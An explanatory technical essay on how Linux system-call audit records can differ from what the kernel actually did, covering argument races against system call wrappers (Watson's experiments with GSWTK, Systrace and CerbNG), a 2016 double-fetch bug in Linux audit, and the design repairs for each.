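# How system-call audit records can differ from what actually happened

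## What a system-call audit record states

An audit trail is a log in which an operating system records what programs do. Red Hat's *Auditing the system*, part of its Linux manual, gives the purpose as finding out who violated a security policy and what they did. On Linux, much of the trail consists of records of system calls, the requests that programs make to the core of the operating system. Investigators and intrusion detectors use these records to infer what happened. Their inferences can be wrong because a record misdescribes the call, an effect left no record, or a correct record doesn't show what somebody was doing and why.

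### The kernel and the programs it serves

The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the disk, the network and the memory. A process is a running program together with its memory and whatever it has open. A process can contain several threads, which are separate sequences of instructions that run side by side and share the process's memory. This memory is called user memory, and any of the process's threads can change it at any moment, even while the kernel is handling another thread's request. The kernel has its own memory, which ordinary programs cannot read or write.

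A process cannot access the disk directly. To open a file, it puts the system call's number and up to six arguments in processor registers, then switches the processor into the kernel. The kernel does the work and returns a number. Other system calls read from a file, delete a file name or start another program.

Users refer to files by name, but the Linux kernel has no internal concept of a path, as Schaufler (2011) explained on the *linux-audit* mailing list. It works with inodes, which are the file system's identifiers and data structures for files, and with blocks of data. A directory entry attaches one name to one inode, and a pathname such as /etc/ssh/sshd_config is a route through several directories that the kernel follows one component at a time. After finding the inode and allowing the access, the kernel gives the process a file descriptor, a small number that identifies the open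 file in later calls. Several names can lead to the same inode and names can change, so a recorded pathname may fail to identify a file.

### Direct and indirect arguments

Watson's *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* distinguishes direct from indirect arguments. A direct argument, such as a process number, is a value in a register or on the stack. The kernel copies it once, at the start of the call, and any checking or logging code placed around the call uses that same copy. An indirect argument, such as a pathname, a network address or the data for a write, sits in user memory. The program passes only a pointer (its address), and the kernel fetches the contents later, when it needs them.

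The call that opens a file has three direct arguments and one indirect argument. The direct arguments are, in order, the address of the pathname, a number that encodes how the program wants to use the file, and the permissions for a file the call may have to create. The indirect argument is the characters of the pathname, which another thread can overwrite until the kernel has copied them. Logging code that makes its own copy at a different moment may get different characters from the ones the kernel used.

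### One event, record by record

In an example from Red Hat's *Understanding Audit log files*, an administrator adds a rule to watch the configuration file of the remote-login service, and an ordinary user then tries to display that file with `cat`. This produces one event made of four records, which share a time stamp and serial number.

The SYSCALL record comes first. It contains `syscall=2`, the number for "open" on this type of processor, and `success=no exit=-13`, the error code for "permission denied". The fields `a0` to `a3` give the contents of four registers in hexadecimal. Here `a0` is the address of the pathname in cat's memory, which is useless after cat exits, and `a1=0` means that cat requested read-only access. `a2` and `a3` hold leftover values, because "open" uses a third argument only when the call may create a file and has no fourth. Other fields give the process number,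 the program (`exe="/bin/cat"`) and several user numbers. One of these, `auid`, identifies the account that originally logged in and stays the same when the user switches accounts.

The CWD record holds the current working directory, which the kernel uses to resolve any pathname that does not begin with a slash. The PATH record holds the name the program supplied and the file's inode number (409248), device, owner and permissions. Only root, the administrator's account, may read this file, which explains the refusal. The last record in the event, PROCTITLE, holds the command line.

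A successful open looks much the same. Schaufler's correspondent, John Feuerstein, had traced a small test program, and his log has an open with `name="dir"`, a working directory of /tmp and `exit=3`. Together, these fields mean that the program opened /tmp/dir and received descriptor 3. The event doesn't show whether the program then read anything, because reading takes a separate call.

The kernel captures these fields at different times, though they appear together in the log. In Faith's *auditsc.c*, the kernel source file for system-call auditing (April 2026 copy), the code keeps a scratch area for each thread. Audit hooks, the points in the kernel's code that make or fill in a record, add to this area as the call proceeds.

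| Fields | Where the kernel gets them | When |
|---|---|---|
| Call number, `a0`–`a3`, time stamp | Registers and the system clock | On entry to the call |
| Name in PATH | The kernel's own copy of the pathname | When the kernel copies it from user memory |
| Directory in CWD | The process's current directory | When the event acquires its first name |
| Inode, device, owner, permissions in PATH | The inode | When the kernel looks the name up |
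| `success`, `exit` | The call's return value | On exit from the call |
| Process, user and program fields | The kernel's data about the process | On exit |
| Argument strings in EXECVE | The new program's memory | On exit |

When the call exits, the kernel compares the scratch area with the administrator's rules. If a rule matches, the kernel writes all the records. Otherwise, it normally discards them. The time stamp marks the start of the call, but the user IDs describe the process at the end, so if the call changes those IDs, the record shows the new ones. Missing fields are also informative. A PATH record has no inode number if the lookup never found a file, and a SYSCALL record has no `success` field if the process ended before the call returned.

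Starting a program adds an EXECVE record. For the cat command above, it would hold `argc=2`, `a0="cat"` and `a1="/etc/ssh/sshd_config"`. The labels are confusing because `a0` is a string in the EXECVE record but an address in the SYSCALL record of the same event. That address refers to the old program's memory, which the kernel has discarded by the time it writes the record. While starting the program, the kernel copies the argument strings into the new program's memory, and the hook at that point records only how many there are. The audit code reads the strings back from the new program's memory when the system call exits. If it cannot read them, it kills the process.

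### Accurate, complete, interpretable

An audit trail is accurate if its records match what the kernel did. Suppose a program asks to open notes.txt. After the kernel copies the pathname, but before a separate logger makes its own copy, a second thread changes the name in the program's memory to payroll.txt. The kernel opens notes.txt, but the log shows payroll.txt. Watson uses the term time-of-audit-to-time-of-use (TOATTOU) for this fault, in which the value in the trail differs from the value the kernel acted on. The name in a Linux PATH record is not subject to this race because Faith's code keeps the kernel's own copy of the pathname, but other loggers and other arguments can be.

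An audit trail is complete if every relevant effect has a record. When a program crashes, the kernel may save the program's memory to a file, called a core dump. MIT's *System call interposition* (2025), a set of lecture notes, points out that no open call precedes that write. Faith's code records the crash, with the process, the program and the signal that ended it, but does not record the file's name. For SIGQUIT, a signal that users can send from the keyboard and that also produces a core dump by default, the code skips the crash record, with the comment "don't care for those".

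The property means very little unless the scope of "relevant" is stated. SUSE's manual, *Understanding Linux audit*, describes a system that "reliably collects information about any security-relevant event", but this can hold only for events the rules cover. Kennel (2018), in *All-Seeing Eye or Blind Man?*, examined a default installation of CentOS 7, a free relative of Red Hat's system, and found its rule set essentially empty. He then ran a vulnerability scanner against it under different published rule sets. One set logged accesses to the file of password hashes during the scanner's login attempts. Another, written for the US Defense Department, did not, because it watches that file only for writes and attribute changes. Whether the second log was complete depends on whether reading password hashes counts as relevant, and most investigators would probably want it to.

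An audit trail is interpretable if a reader can tell what activity its records represent. Red Hat's *Defining Audit Rules* gives a rule that labels both deletions and renames "delete", so a search for that label also returns files that still exist under another name. Real deletions are harder to interpret. Suppose the trail shows that last month's web-server log was successfully deleted at three in the morning, with the correct file and account and no missing information. Either a scheduled clean-up or an intruder removing evidence could have produced that record.

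### The semantic gap

The semantic gap is the difference between what a low-level record states and what its reader wants to know. Researchers also use the phrase for the problem of inspecting a virtual machine from outside, where the observer has raw memory and wants to know about files and processes. The MIT notes give the reason for the gap in system calls when they explain why it is hard to decide which calls to allow. The meaning of a pointer depends on the contents of the caller's memory, the meaning of a relative filename depends on the current directory, and the meaning of descriptor 5 depends on what the process opened earlier.

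Kennel gives an example of a record from the remote-login service that shows a successful call to setxattr, which attaches a named attribute to a file. Three of the four logged arguments are the addresses of the path, the attribute's name and its value. The fourth is the value's length, 39 bytes (hexadecimal 27). The standard search tool translates the call number and the user numbers but leaves the addresses as they are. A PATH record in the same event can identify the file, but Faith's code has no record type for the attribute's name or value, so a reader can learn only the value's length.

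Even people who document the format can misread it. Red Hat's explanation of the file-open event reads the device field `fd:00` as /dev/fd/0, which is a process's own standard input. Faith's code prints that field as two hexadecimal numbers, so `fd` is 253, the number of a device driver, and not a reference to file descriptors. The explanation also misquotes `a2`, but this is harmless because the call ignored it.

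Better tools or more recorded context can supply some of what an audit record leaves out. For example, the working directory turns a relative file name into a full path, and an earlier open call identifies the file a descriptor refers to. They can't supply the purpose of a call, because the kernel handles a deletion the same way whatever the reason for it, and no field in the event could hold that reason.

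### What a reader may infer

If the trail is accurate, the reader can conclude from the record of the refused attempt to print the configuration file that at 14:36:03 UTC on 28 March 2013 a process running /bin/cat, in a session that began with a login to account 1000, requested read access to inode 409248 under the name /etc/ssh/sshd_config, and that the kernel refused. Tying the attempt to a person rather than an account takes other evidence, since somebody else may have had the password.

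If the audit trail is complete, investigators can also draw conclusions from missing records. If the trail covers every route to the file's contents and shows no successful access from that session, the user did not get the contents through that session. This is probably the inference investigators most want to make, but an incomplete trail does not support it.

With interpretability, the reader can also explain the attempt, for instance as an administrator forgetting to switch to the root account or a stranger looking for weaknesses in the login service. The four records fit both explanations, so interpretability would have to come from surrounding events or from outside the trail. All of these inferences also assume that nobody has altered the log since the kernel produced it.

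## When the logged argument is not the one the kernel used

An investigator can safely assume that the kernel acted on the file name in a Linux PATH record, but not on one logged by a system call wrapper, which many other security tools have relied on. A wrapper is code that runs just before and just after the kernel handles a call and can log the call, refuse it or change its arguments. *Concurrency and security* (Watson, 2014), a set of lecture slides, describes wrappers as a popular technique of the 1990s and 2000s that needed no kernel source code and that almost all commercial anti-virus systems used. A wrapper makes its own copy of a pathname or any other indirect argument, so the log is wrong if the program changes the argument between the wrapper's copy and the kernel's.

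### How a false name gets into the trail

Suppose a user is allowed to read both notes.txt and payroll.txt but wants no record of opening payroll.txt. The user's program has two threads, and a wrapper logs the name of each file the program asks to open.

| Step | Event | Name in the program's memory | Name in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thread A asks to open a file and passes the address of its name | notes.txt | none yet |
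| 2 | The wrapper copies the name and logs it | notes.txt | notes.txt |
| 3 | Thread B overwrites the name | payroll.txt | notes.txt |
| 4 | The kernel makes its own copy of the name | payroll.txt | notes.txt |
| 5 | The kernel opens payroll.txt and returns descriptor 3 | payroll.txt | notes.txt |

The log now names a file that the kernel never opened, and nothing about the record looks odd. The process, account and time are right, and if the wrapper also logs the result, it correctly logs a successful open that returned descriptor 3. The mistake also affects how later reads are interpreted, because their records contain only the descriptor. An investigator who looks up where the program got that descriptor will conclude that the program read notes.txt.

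The kernel's own permission check still works, because the kernel checks the file it is about to open. A user without permission to read payroll.txt would get an error. The race defeats only the wrapper, so it matters where people rely on the wrapper for something the kernel doesn't do, such as keeping the log or enforcing stricter rules.

Logging the argument after the call does not help, because the program can swap in a harmless name once the kernel has copied the real one. The program can have a long time to do this. Watson points out that a call that connects to another machine copies the address and then waits for a reply, and other threads can run during the wait.

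### Checking, logging and replacing

Watson names these faults by what the wrapper does with the argument. In a time-of-check-to-time-of-use (TOCTTOU) fault, the wrapper checks one value and the kernel uses another, so the program gets around an access rule. In the example, a wrapper with a rule against opening payroll.txt would have checked notes.txt and allowed the call.

The false log entry in the payroll example is a time-of-audit-to-time-of-use (TOATTOU) fault. The program may not have broken any rule, but an intrusion detector that relies on the audit trail will evaluate the wrong file and may not raise an alarm.

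The third type, time-of-replacement-to-time-of-use (TORTTOU), can arise only when a wrapper changes arguments. The wrapper writes a substitute into the program's memory, and the program changes it again before the kernel reads it. Watson demonstrated this against Sysjail, a tool that confines programs to part of a machine and to one network address. When a program asked to receive connections on any address, Sysjail replaced the requested address with the permitted one. Watson's program restored the original address before the kernel read it, and so escaped the restriction. If Sysjail had logged its own substitute, the log would have contained an address that the kernel never used.

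### Changed values and changed meanings

The payroll example depends on an argument that the program can still change after the call has begun. A program normally can't change direct arguments at that point, because the wrapper and the kernel share a single copy of them. However, a process can still alter them through the interfaces that debuggers use, as Garfinkel notes in *Traps and Pitfalls*, an account of problems met while building the sandbox Janus.

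Unfortunately, much of what an investigator wants to know is in the indirect arguments, which include pathnames, network addresses, file data, group lists and resource limits.

Watson calls a race syntactic if the literal value of an argument changes between the two readings, as notes.txt changed to payroll.txt. In a semantic race, the value stays the same but what it refers to changes. Garfinkel gives an example with sockets, which are network endpoints that a process refers to by descriptor number. Suppose a sandbox lets a program use port 80 for the TCP protocol but not for UDP. Descriptor 7 refers to a TCP socket when the program asks to attach it to port 80, so the sandbox approves the call. Before the kernel acts, another thread closes descriptor 7 and makes the number refer to a UDP socket. The kernel then attaches the UDP socket to the port.

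The direct argument stayed 7 throughout. Direct arguments are immune to syntactic races but not to semantic ones. A log entry that gave only the number would be accurate but incomplete, while one that added "TCP" would be false. Pathnames are also vulnerable to semantic races, because someone can rename a file or directory during a call.

A syntactic race also requires a second thread or process that can write to the memory holding the argument. Partly for this reason, Janus did not support multithreaded programs. Relatively few Linux applications used threads at the time, according to Garfinkel, but a tool with that restriction would now exclude every major web browser.

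### Earlier work on the same fault

The check fault is much older than wrappers. In *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems*, Abbott, Chin and colleagues (1976) examined three commercial systems for the Research in Secured Operating Systems (RISOS) project and already used the phrase "time-of-check to time-of-use". In their example, a program asks the operating system to read a record from a file into the program's memory. The system checks the destination address and queues the request until the device is free. Before then, the program changes the address to one inside the operating system, and the device overwrites the system's instructions with data that the program's user chose. The address was vulnerable because it was stored in the program's memory, whereas a Linux program reading a file passes the equivalent address as a direct argument.

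Abbott and colleagues also noted that operating systems did not normally record file accesses. A race could therefore have falsified little in the audit trail, which may be why they discussed the fault only as a way around access checks.

The Protection Analysis project at the University of Southern California next tried to understand such vulnerabilities and, where possible, find ways to detect them automatically (Bisbey and Hollingworth, 1978, *Protection Analysis*). Carlstedt (1978), in *Protection Errors in Operating Systems*, a study from the same project, described a privileged routine that validated its parameters and then read them again to decide what to do. A user could arrange for the parameters to change between the two reads. Carlstedt observed that such faults rarely show up by accident, because two processes usually have to touch the same data within a very small interval.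 They are also hard to understand and find, which in his view made them attractive to malicious users.

Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, studied privileged programs that check a file by name in one system call and use it by name in another. They called the problem a binding flaw, because the name may no longer be bound to the same file at the second call. Their prototype search tool flagged 24 possible cases in the mail program sendmail, and manual analysis confirmed five. They also suggested that analysts could find such races in a sufficiently detailed audit log. That works only if the log records the names the kernel used, which a wrapper cannot guarantee.

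Bishop and Dilger studied the interval between two calls, whereas Watson studied an interval inside a single call. He wrote in 2007 that he knew of no earlier research on the audit and replacement faults. Garfinkel had already warned in 2003 that argument races and similar races could mislead intrusion detection systems, but Garfinkel's examples all involved getting past a sandbox.

### Watson's experiments

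Watson attacked three wrapper packages. One of them, the Generic Software Wrappers Toolkit (GSWTK), runs entirely in the kernel and comes with ready-made wrappers for access control, logging and intrusion detection. He attacked some of these wrappers and then inspected the rest. Of the 23 wrappers for Unix or for all platforms, 16 had at least one vulnerability.

The figure therefore combines successful attacks with faults that Watson found by inspection. His lecture slides also describe the 23 as demonstration wrappers, so the proportion says little about how many commercial products were vulnerable. It is better evidence that the mistake comes easily to people who write wrappers. The pattern within the set is more informative than the total:

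| Wrapper | Purpose | What the race allows |
|---|---|---|
| callcount | Count system calls | No race found |
| noadmin | Deny all privileged operations | No race found |
| seq-kernel.wr | Detect intrusions from the sequence of calls | No race found |
| life | Log the life cycle of processes | A false path for a new program |
| conwatch | Track network connections | A hidden address or port |
| imapd.wr | Detect unusual behavior by a mail server | Missing alerts |
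| dbexec | Allow only listed programs to run | A program that is not on the list can run |

The three wrappers without a race rely on the system-call number or on the kernel's own data about the process's privileges, which a program cannot rewrite in its own memory. The four vulnerable wrappers rely on pathnames or network addresses. A detector that looks only at the order of calls therefore avoids the race, but it cannot use file names.

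The second package, Systrace, came with the OpenBSD and NetBSD operating systems and let an ordinary process decide on another process's system calls. Watson tested it with a prerelease version of Sudo, a program that lets authorized users run commands with another user's rights, often the administrator's. This version had a monitor mode that used Systrace to log every command started within a Sudo session. Watson replaced the command lines so that the log recorded the wrong ones, and he reported that this hid all of the attacker's further activity in the audit trail.

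This is probably his most serious result for auditing. Organizations that give people administrator rights through Sudo often rely on the command log to find out what those people did. A command line is also easier to understand than most records, so readers are inclined to believe it. The result applied to a feature that Sudo's developers had not yet released, and it does not apply to Sudo's ordinary log of the command that a user types after `sudo`.

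CerbNG, the third package, was an add-on for the FreeBSD operating system that applied an administrator's rules to system calls. One of the rules supplied with it logged the command line whenever one program started another. Watson again got false command lines into the audit trail. CerbNG had protections meant to stop programs from changing arguments during a call, but Watson found several faults in them.

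The attacks on GSWTK worked on machines with one processor and with several. With several processors, one thread can change the argument while the kernel is working on another thread's call. On a single processor, the attacker's thread can run only when the kernel pauses, which happens whenever it waits for a disk or a network.

### Why narrowing the window does not fix the race

The race window is the time between the wrapper's copy and the kernel's. Shortening it, for instance by speeding up the wrapper, might reduce the danger. Watson's measurements allow a rough test of this, because the packages had very different windows. In GSWTK they were often between 5,000 and 15,000 processor cycles, or about 1.6 to 4.7 microseconds on his 3.2 GHz machine. Systrace had to switch to another process and back, so its windows exceeded 100,000 cycles, or about 31 microseconds. For the command lines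 in the Sudo test, the window was more than 430,000 cycles.

Watson reported a success rate of 100% across the packages and no measurable difference in the effort an attack took, even though GSWTK's windows were ten times shorter. If attackers had to rely on luck, the shorter windows should have given GSWTK some protection. Watson did not say how many attempts the percentage was based on, so it does not prove that an attack can never fail.

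The hope that a shorter window will help comes from thinking about accidents. If two unrelated programs happen to use the same data, a window one tenth as long should produce roughly one tenth as many errors. This reasoning made file races look unimportant for a long time. In *File-based Race Condition Attacks on Multiprocessors Are Practical Threat*, Wei and Pu write that people had considered them "low risk" because attacks seldom succeeded. They cite an attack on the text editor vi that succeeded only a few percent of the time for files smaller than a megabyte, and argue that multiprocessor machines remove much of the uncertainty in such attacks.

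An attacker racing a wrapper has a further advantage, because the same program makes the call and changes the argument. The program can also try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, 300 attempts give a chance of about 95%.

One argument for a shorter window is that somebody who wants to hide from an audit trail may not be able to risk many failures. If thread B in the payroll example changes the name too early, the wrapper copies payroll.txt and the log is correct. A window short enough to cause many such failures would leave evidence of the attempt. Watson's results show no sign of frequent failures at 5,000 cycles, and they don't cover windows much shorter than that.

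A designer would also have trouble keeping the window that short. Watson's paper puts the window at 10,000 to 100,000 cycles for races between processors, and at more than a million when the kernel has to wait for a disk or a network. One principle at the end of Watson's lecture is that every narrow race window can be widened in a way the designer does not expect. A reliable repair therefore has to make the log and the kernel use the same value, however short the window is.

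### Why wrappers looked sound

Wrappers were not an obviously careless design. They resemble a reference monitor, which is the part of an idealized secure system that decides every request for access. James Anderson set out three requirements for a reference monitor in a 1972 study for the US Air Force, and a wrapper appears to meet all of them. The case for trusting one runs roughly like this:

1. Programs cannot tamper with the wrapper, because it runs in the kernel's protected memory.
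2. It is always invoked, because it sits on the path that every system call takes.
3. It is small enough for people to analyze and test, because its code is separate from the rest of the kernel.
4. Therefore, it checks or logs what the kernel actually does.

In the payroll example, nobody altered the wrapper's code, and the wrapper ran when it should have and did what its programmer intended. The conclusion was still false because it also depends on the kernel carrying out the same request that the wrapper examined, a premise the list leaves out. This premise would be true if system calls were atomic, meaning that nothing could change between the start of a call and its end. They are not atomic, so a program can change the request after the wrapper reads it and before the kernel does.

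Watson's lecture traces the oversight to the usual diagram of a wrapper, with programs at the top, the kernel at the bottom and the wrapper in between. The slide reads "No time axis in neat picture". The diagram correctly shows every call passing through the wrapper, but it cannot show that the wrapper and the kernel read the same memory at different moments.

One can defend Anderson's list by taking "tamper-proof" to cover the information a monitor relies on as well as its code. A wrapper would then fail the first requirement, since a program can rewrite an argument that the wrapper has just examined. This seems a fair reading, but it makes the third requirement harder to meet. Someone who reviews only the wrapper may miss the fault, which lies in how the wrapper and the kernel interact. The reviewer also has to know when and where the kernel copies each argument, and Watson notes that knowledge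 of how arguments are laid out is spread across many layers of the kernel. Kernel code can make the same mistake without a wrapper if it reads a program's memory twice and assumes that both readings agree.

Watson's blog post summarizing the work, *USENIX WOOT07, Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2007), concludes that wrappers are "a bad idea" unless someone is willing to rewrite the operating system around message passing. In such a system, the program passes all of a call's arguments at once, and the wrapper and the kernel use the same values, which would end syntactic races. Semantic races would remain, because a descriptor could still come to refer to a different socket after the wrapper looked it up.

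## Ways to record the value the kernel acts on

Watson's false log entries arose because the wrapper and the kernel read the same memory at different times. Designers can prevent such entries by keeping the memory from changing between the two reads, or by having the logger record the value the kernel read. Either approach can stop syntactic races. Semantic races are harder to stop because the text of the argument stays the same, so the logger has to identify which file or connection the kernel used.

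| Repair | Effect on syntactic races | Effect on semantic races | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check again after the call | Detects some | Detects some | Too late to undo some effects |
| Write-protect the argument's memory | Stops them if no other route to the memory is open | None | Disrupts some honest multithreaded programs |
| Cache the argument in the kernel | Stops them | None | Extra copying and new kernel copy routines |
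| Pass all arguments in one message | Stops them | None | Entry code must know the layout of every call's arguments |
| Let a proxy open the file | Stops them | Can stop them if the proxy checks the file it opened | Messages to another process |
| Put hooks inside the kernel | Stops them if the hook uses the kernel's copy | Stops them while the right locks are held | Changes to the kernel |

### Checking again after the call

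Lee Badger, who worked on GSWTK, suggested letting a call run, then having the wrapper check for harmful changes and take some remedial action if it finds any. Watson doubted this would work. Some calls have effects that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a file name or contacting another machine, and the later check is also subject to a race condition.

The first objection matters less for a log than for an access rule, because a logger only has to correct its entry. But it still needs the correct value. In the payroll example, thread B could put the name notes.txt back before the wrapper read it again. The wrapper could instead look up what descriptor 3 refers to in the kernel, but by then another thread might have closed descriptor 3 and opened notes.txt under the same number.

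### Keeping the argument still

Pawel Dawidek, one of CerbNG's developers, experimented with making the memory that holds an argument read-only until the call ends. Processors protect memory in pages, typically of 4,096 bytes, so any other data on the same page also becomes read-only. A thread that tries to update an unrelated variable on that page can get an unexpected fault.

The protection also has to cover every way a program can change the memory. One physical page can appear at several addresses, and a program can change a page that belongs to a file by writing to the file. A program can also replace the protected page in its address space with a writable one. Watson found that CerbNG protected some pages incorrectly and left race windows while it copied arguments.

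Systrace kept a separate copy of the arguments. *Improving Host Security with System Call Policies* (Provos, 2003) describes a design in which the kernel holds the approved arguments in a buffer that the program can read but not write, so that a multithreaded program cannot change them after the check. Four years later, however, Watson reported that Systrace put the copies in the "stack gap", a reserved area of the process's own memory that all its threads can write to. Watson's tests on OpenBSD indicated that even a program without threads could replace this area with memory it shared with another process. The code Watson tested probably did not match the published design.

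Caching is a sounder version of the same idea. *SLIC* (Ghormley, Petrou and colleagues, 1998) describes a system for adding extensions to existing operating systems. When an extension or the kernel first copies an argument from a program's memory, SLIC keeps the copy in kernel memory, and later reads by the same thread use that copy. In the payroll example, the wrapper and the kernel would both get notes.txt, whatever thread B did in between.

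This works only if the kernel uses the cache too, so SLIC has to replace the kernel's routines for copying from user memory. Ghormley and colleagues reported that invoking an extension adds about as much overhead as a procedure call, but Watson considered the performance penalty significant because SLIC has to copy and cache every indirect argument. Arguments that a single call both reads and writes, as in some forms of asynchronous input and output, are also hard to handle with caching or page protection. None of the protected systems Watson examined handled these arguments correctly, although their sample policies didn't control the affected calls.

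### Why the same text can still refer to another file

Suppose a wrapper with a perfect cache copies the name /tmp/work/notes.txt, looks it up and logs inode 5001. Before the kernel opens the file, another process renames payroll.txt to notes.txt in the same directory. The kernel uses the cached name but opens inode 5002, so the log has the correct name and the wrong inode.

The cache and the page protection both preserve the characters of the name, but neither locks the directory that determines what the name refers to. Watson explains that these schemes don't synchronize with the kernel services that interpret the argument. Checking again doesn't solve this, since the other process can restore the original file before the second lookup.

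The sandbox J2, the second version of Janus, copied pathnames and network addresses into a kernel buffer and made the kernel use those copies. While copying a pathname, it resolved any symbolic links, which are files that redirect to another name. Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum reported in *Ostia* (2004) that the copying prevented some races but not others. Systrace, another sandbox, also resolved links before it checked a path, and then stopped the kernel from following any during the call.

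Provos claimed that an adversary could no longer change which resource a name led to. That claim seems too strong, because the ban on links blocks an attacker who inserts a link but not one who renames an ordinary file or directory.

### Letting a proxy open the file

Message passing gives the wrapper and the kernel the same argument values, but the code that receives a call then needs to know the layout of all its arguments. Ostia avoids that change to the kernel by sending only certain requests as messages, to another process that acts for the program. Garfinkel and colleagues call this process an agent. It handles a request to open a file as follows:

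1. A library in the program's memory turns the call into a message and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent checks the request against the user's policy.
3. If the policy allows it, the agent opens the file and sends the resulting descriptor back.
4. The program reads or writes through the descriptor without involving the agent again.

An addition to the kernel of about 200 lines of code refuses direct attempts to open files or create network connections, so a program gains nothing by skipping the library. If the agent keeps a log, it can record the name it passes to the kernel, and the program cannot change that name because it is in the agent's memory. Plash, a tool by Mark Seaborn, also uses a separate process to look up file names and pass descriptors to the program.

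The agent still has the binding flaw that Bishop and Dilger described if it checks a name in one call and opens it in another. It can avoid the flaw by opening the file first and asking the kernel which inode the new descriptor refers to. It can then check and log that inode before it gives the program the descriptor. Until then, the program cannot close the descriptor or make it refer to something else. Garfinkel and colleagues argue more generally that an agent can exclude races because it controls how the access happens, whereas a filter can only allow or deny a call that it does not carry out itself.

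To stay fast, Ostia does not intercept reads and writes, which is its main limitation for auditing. The agent's log could show that the program obtained access to payroll.txt, but not whether it read any of the file.

Each open also requires an exchange with another process. Provos's measurements of Systrace give a rough idea of how long this takes. On a 1.14 GHz machine, a trivial system call took 0.35 microseconds without monitoring, 0.46 when the kernel applied the policy itself, and almost 38 when a separate process had to decide. Adding that delay to every small read would slow programs too much, but they usually open files much less often than they read from them.

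### Hooks inside the kernel

Operating system developers later began building security hooks into the kernel, so extensions no longer had to intercept calls from outside. Linux has Linux Security Modules, and FreeBSD and Mac OS X have the TrustedBSD MAC Framework.

These hooks sit inside the kernel functions that carry out the system call. By the time the kernel reaches a hook that controls opening a file, it has copied the pathname and found the inode. It then passes the inode to the extension. In the payroll example, the extension would receive the inode of payroll.txt whatever thread B did to the name.

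An object can also change after the hook has examined it, unless the kernel holds a lock that makes other threads wait before modifying the object. The TrustedBSD framework checks at each hook that the kernel holds the expected locks, so an extension can rely on them. The kauth framework in NetBSD and Mac OS X lets an extension consult an ordinary process, but the kernel can't hold some locks while it waits for the answer, so a race is possible. Watson therefore concludes that built-in hooks let developers avoid races but don't guarantee that they will.

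Working inside the kernel has drawbacks. Garfinkel and colleagues point out that the kernel's internal interfaces are large, complex and quick to change, and that errors in earlier in-kernel sandboxes had created new vulnerabilities. Also, a hook that decides whether to permit an operation runs before the operation has finished, so a log of permissions would include calls that later failed for other reasons. Linux audit deals with this by adding the result when the call exits.

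### A double fetch in Linux audit

Linux audit runs inside the kernel, but until 2016 it also had a race, which affected the program arguments in the EXECVE record. The fault (CVE-2016-6136) was a double fetch, in which kernel code reads the same user memory twice and assumes that both reads return the same data.

The audit code normally logs an argument as text between quotation marks. If the argument contains characters that could confuse a reader of the log, such as a quotation mark, the code logs the whole argument in hexadecimal instead. Nemec (2016) recorded in *CVE-2016-6136 kernel*, an entry in Red Hat's bug tracker, that the code fetched an argument once to check for such characters and again to log it. If somebody changed the argument between the two fetches, the code could log a quotation mark as plain text, and whatever followed it might look like a separate field.

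In *audit*, the patch that fixed the fault, Moore (2016) acknowledged that the code had a "triple fetch", because it also measured the argument's length before the other two reads. The code that Moore removed made the second copy only if an argument was at least 7,500 bytes long, or at least 3,750 bytes if the first copy contained characters that required hexadecimal. For anything shorter, it logged the same copy that it had examined. Most command lines are far shorter than this, so the double fetch could not affect their text.

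With a long argument, an attacker could make the logged text differ from the text the code had examined and get unencoded characters into the record. The fault did not let the attacker control the argument count, the program's inode, the process and user IDs or the result of the call, because the kernel takes those from its own data. A reader could therefore still trust the record of which program had run and under which account, but not necessarily the full command line.

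Timing the change would also have been hard. A comment in the old code described the new program's memory as not yet "exposed to user-space", meaning ordinary programs could not reach it. The new program had not started running, so it could not rewrite its own arguments. An attacker would probably have needed a second process with permission to write to the new program's memory, for example through a debugging interface. Red Hat rated the security impact moderate.

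Moore's patch reads the argument data once into a kernel buffer, then examines and logs that copy. If an argument is too long for the buffer, the code reads it in pieces and logs them all in hexadecimal. The code still measures the length separately, so Moore called the claim of a single fetch "a tiny white lie". The record format requires a length before the first piece of a very long argument, and the code could know it reliably only by copying the whole argument at once, which Moore considered wasteful. The code replaces the measured length with a trustworthy one where it can. Otherwise, it logs the untrusted number but doesn't use it for anything else.

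With the patch, the audit code logs the same text it examines, but it still reads the arguments back from the new program's memory instead of keeping the kernel's earlier copy. A process that could write to that memory might change an argument before the single read and restore it before the program used it. This would falsify the record for arguments of any length, but it would require the same unusual access.

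### Filters that do not follow pointers

Seccomp, a Linux facility for restricting system calls, avoids argument races by ignoring indirect arguments. A process installs a filter, a small program that the kernel runs at the start of each call. The filter receives the call's number and its direct arguments. For a request to open a file, it gets the address of the pathname but not the name, so it can refuse every request for write access but cannot make an exception for a particular file such as notes.txt.

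A system-call filter cannot inspect a pathname passed by address because it cannot read the memory at that address. Even if it could, another thread could change the pathname before the kernel made its own copy, as with a wrapper. Arguments passed directly avoid this problem but remain open to semantic races.

*Draco*, by Skarlatos, Chen and colleagues, reported that even seccomp's limited checks add substantial overhead, and proposed storing combinations of call numbers and argument values that had already passed. That makes sense for numbers but would be useless for approving pathnames, because a pathname is passed as an address, and the same address can hold a different name on the next call.

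Seccomp can also hand a call to a separate monitoring process, which can read the pathname from the program's memory. This reintroduces the race unless the monitor carries out the request itself, as Ostia's agent does. Newer monitors that copy pathnames at the start of a call have the same race as the old wrappers if the kernel later makes its own copy, even when they run inside the kernel.

### Interposition today

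System call interposition, which places code between programs and the kernel, is still common in debuggers, sandboxes and forensic tools. In *Clair Obscur*, Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues (2025) studied recent methods for Linux and concluded that none was suitable for every purpose. The standard interface ptrace lets a separate process inspect and control each call, but switching between the two processes makes it slow. Syscall User Dispatch (SUD), another standard interface, interrupts the program and runs a handler within it. In a test that repeated a very short system call, the call took about 15 times as long with SUD.

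Two newer tools, zpoline and lazypoline, are much faster because they replace the instruction that enters the kernel with one that jumps to the monitor's code in the same process. Gómez Moreno and colleagues found that neither tool reliably intercepts every call. Both load the monitor through an environment variable, a setting that one program passes to the next. If a program starts another with an empty environment, the new program isn't monitored. The researchers' own test program accidentally started another program this way. Even when the monitor loads, it can miss earlier calls. The simple command `ls` makes more than 100 system calls before the monitor loads. Replacing instructions can also damage a program if the tool misidentifies data as an instruction that enters the kernel.

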